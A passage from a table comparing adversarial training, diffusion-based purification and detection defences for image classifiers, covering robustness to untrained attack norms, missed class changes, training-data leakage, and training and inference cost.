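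| Other attacks | Accuracy under norms not used in training | DiffPure: at most 3.13% on CIFAR-10 under smooth changes | Share of correctly labelled images that an attacker can get rejected |
| Missed changes of class | Altered images that people put in a new class and the model doesn't | The same, after purification | The same, among accepted images |
| Leakage of training data | Success of membership guesses | The same, for the classifier and the generative model | The same, for the classifier and the detector |
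| Training compute | About 11 times as many passes per update with ten-step PGD | Training the generative model | Training the detector and setting its threshold |
| Running cost | None if the architecture is unchanged | Often dozens of extra passes per image, and ten times as many with a vote over ten purifications | Any extra passes, plus the handling of rejected images |
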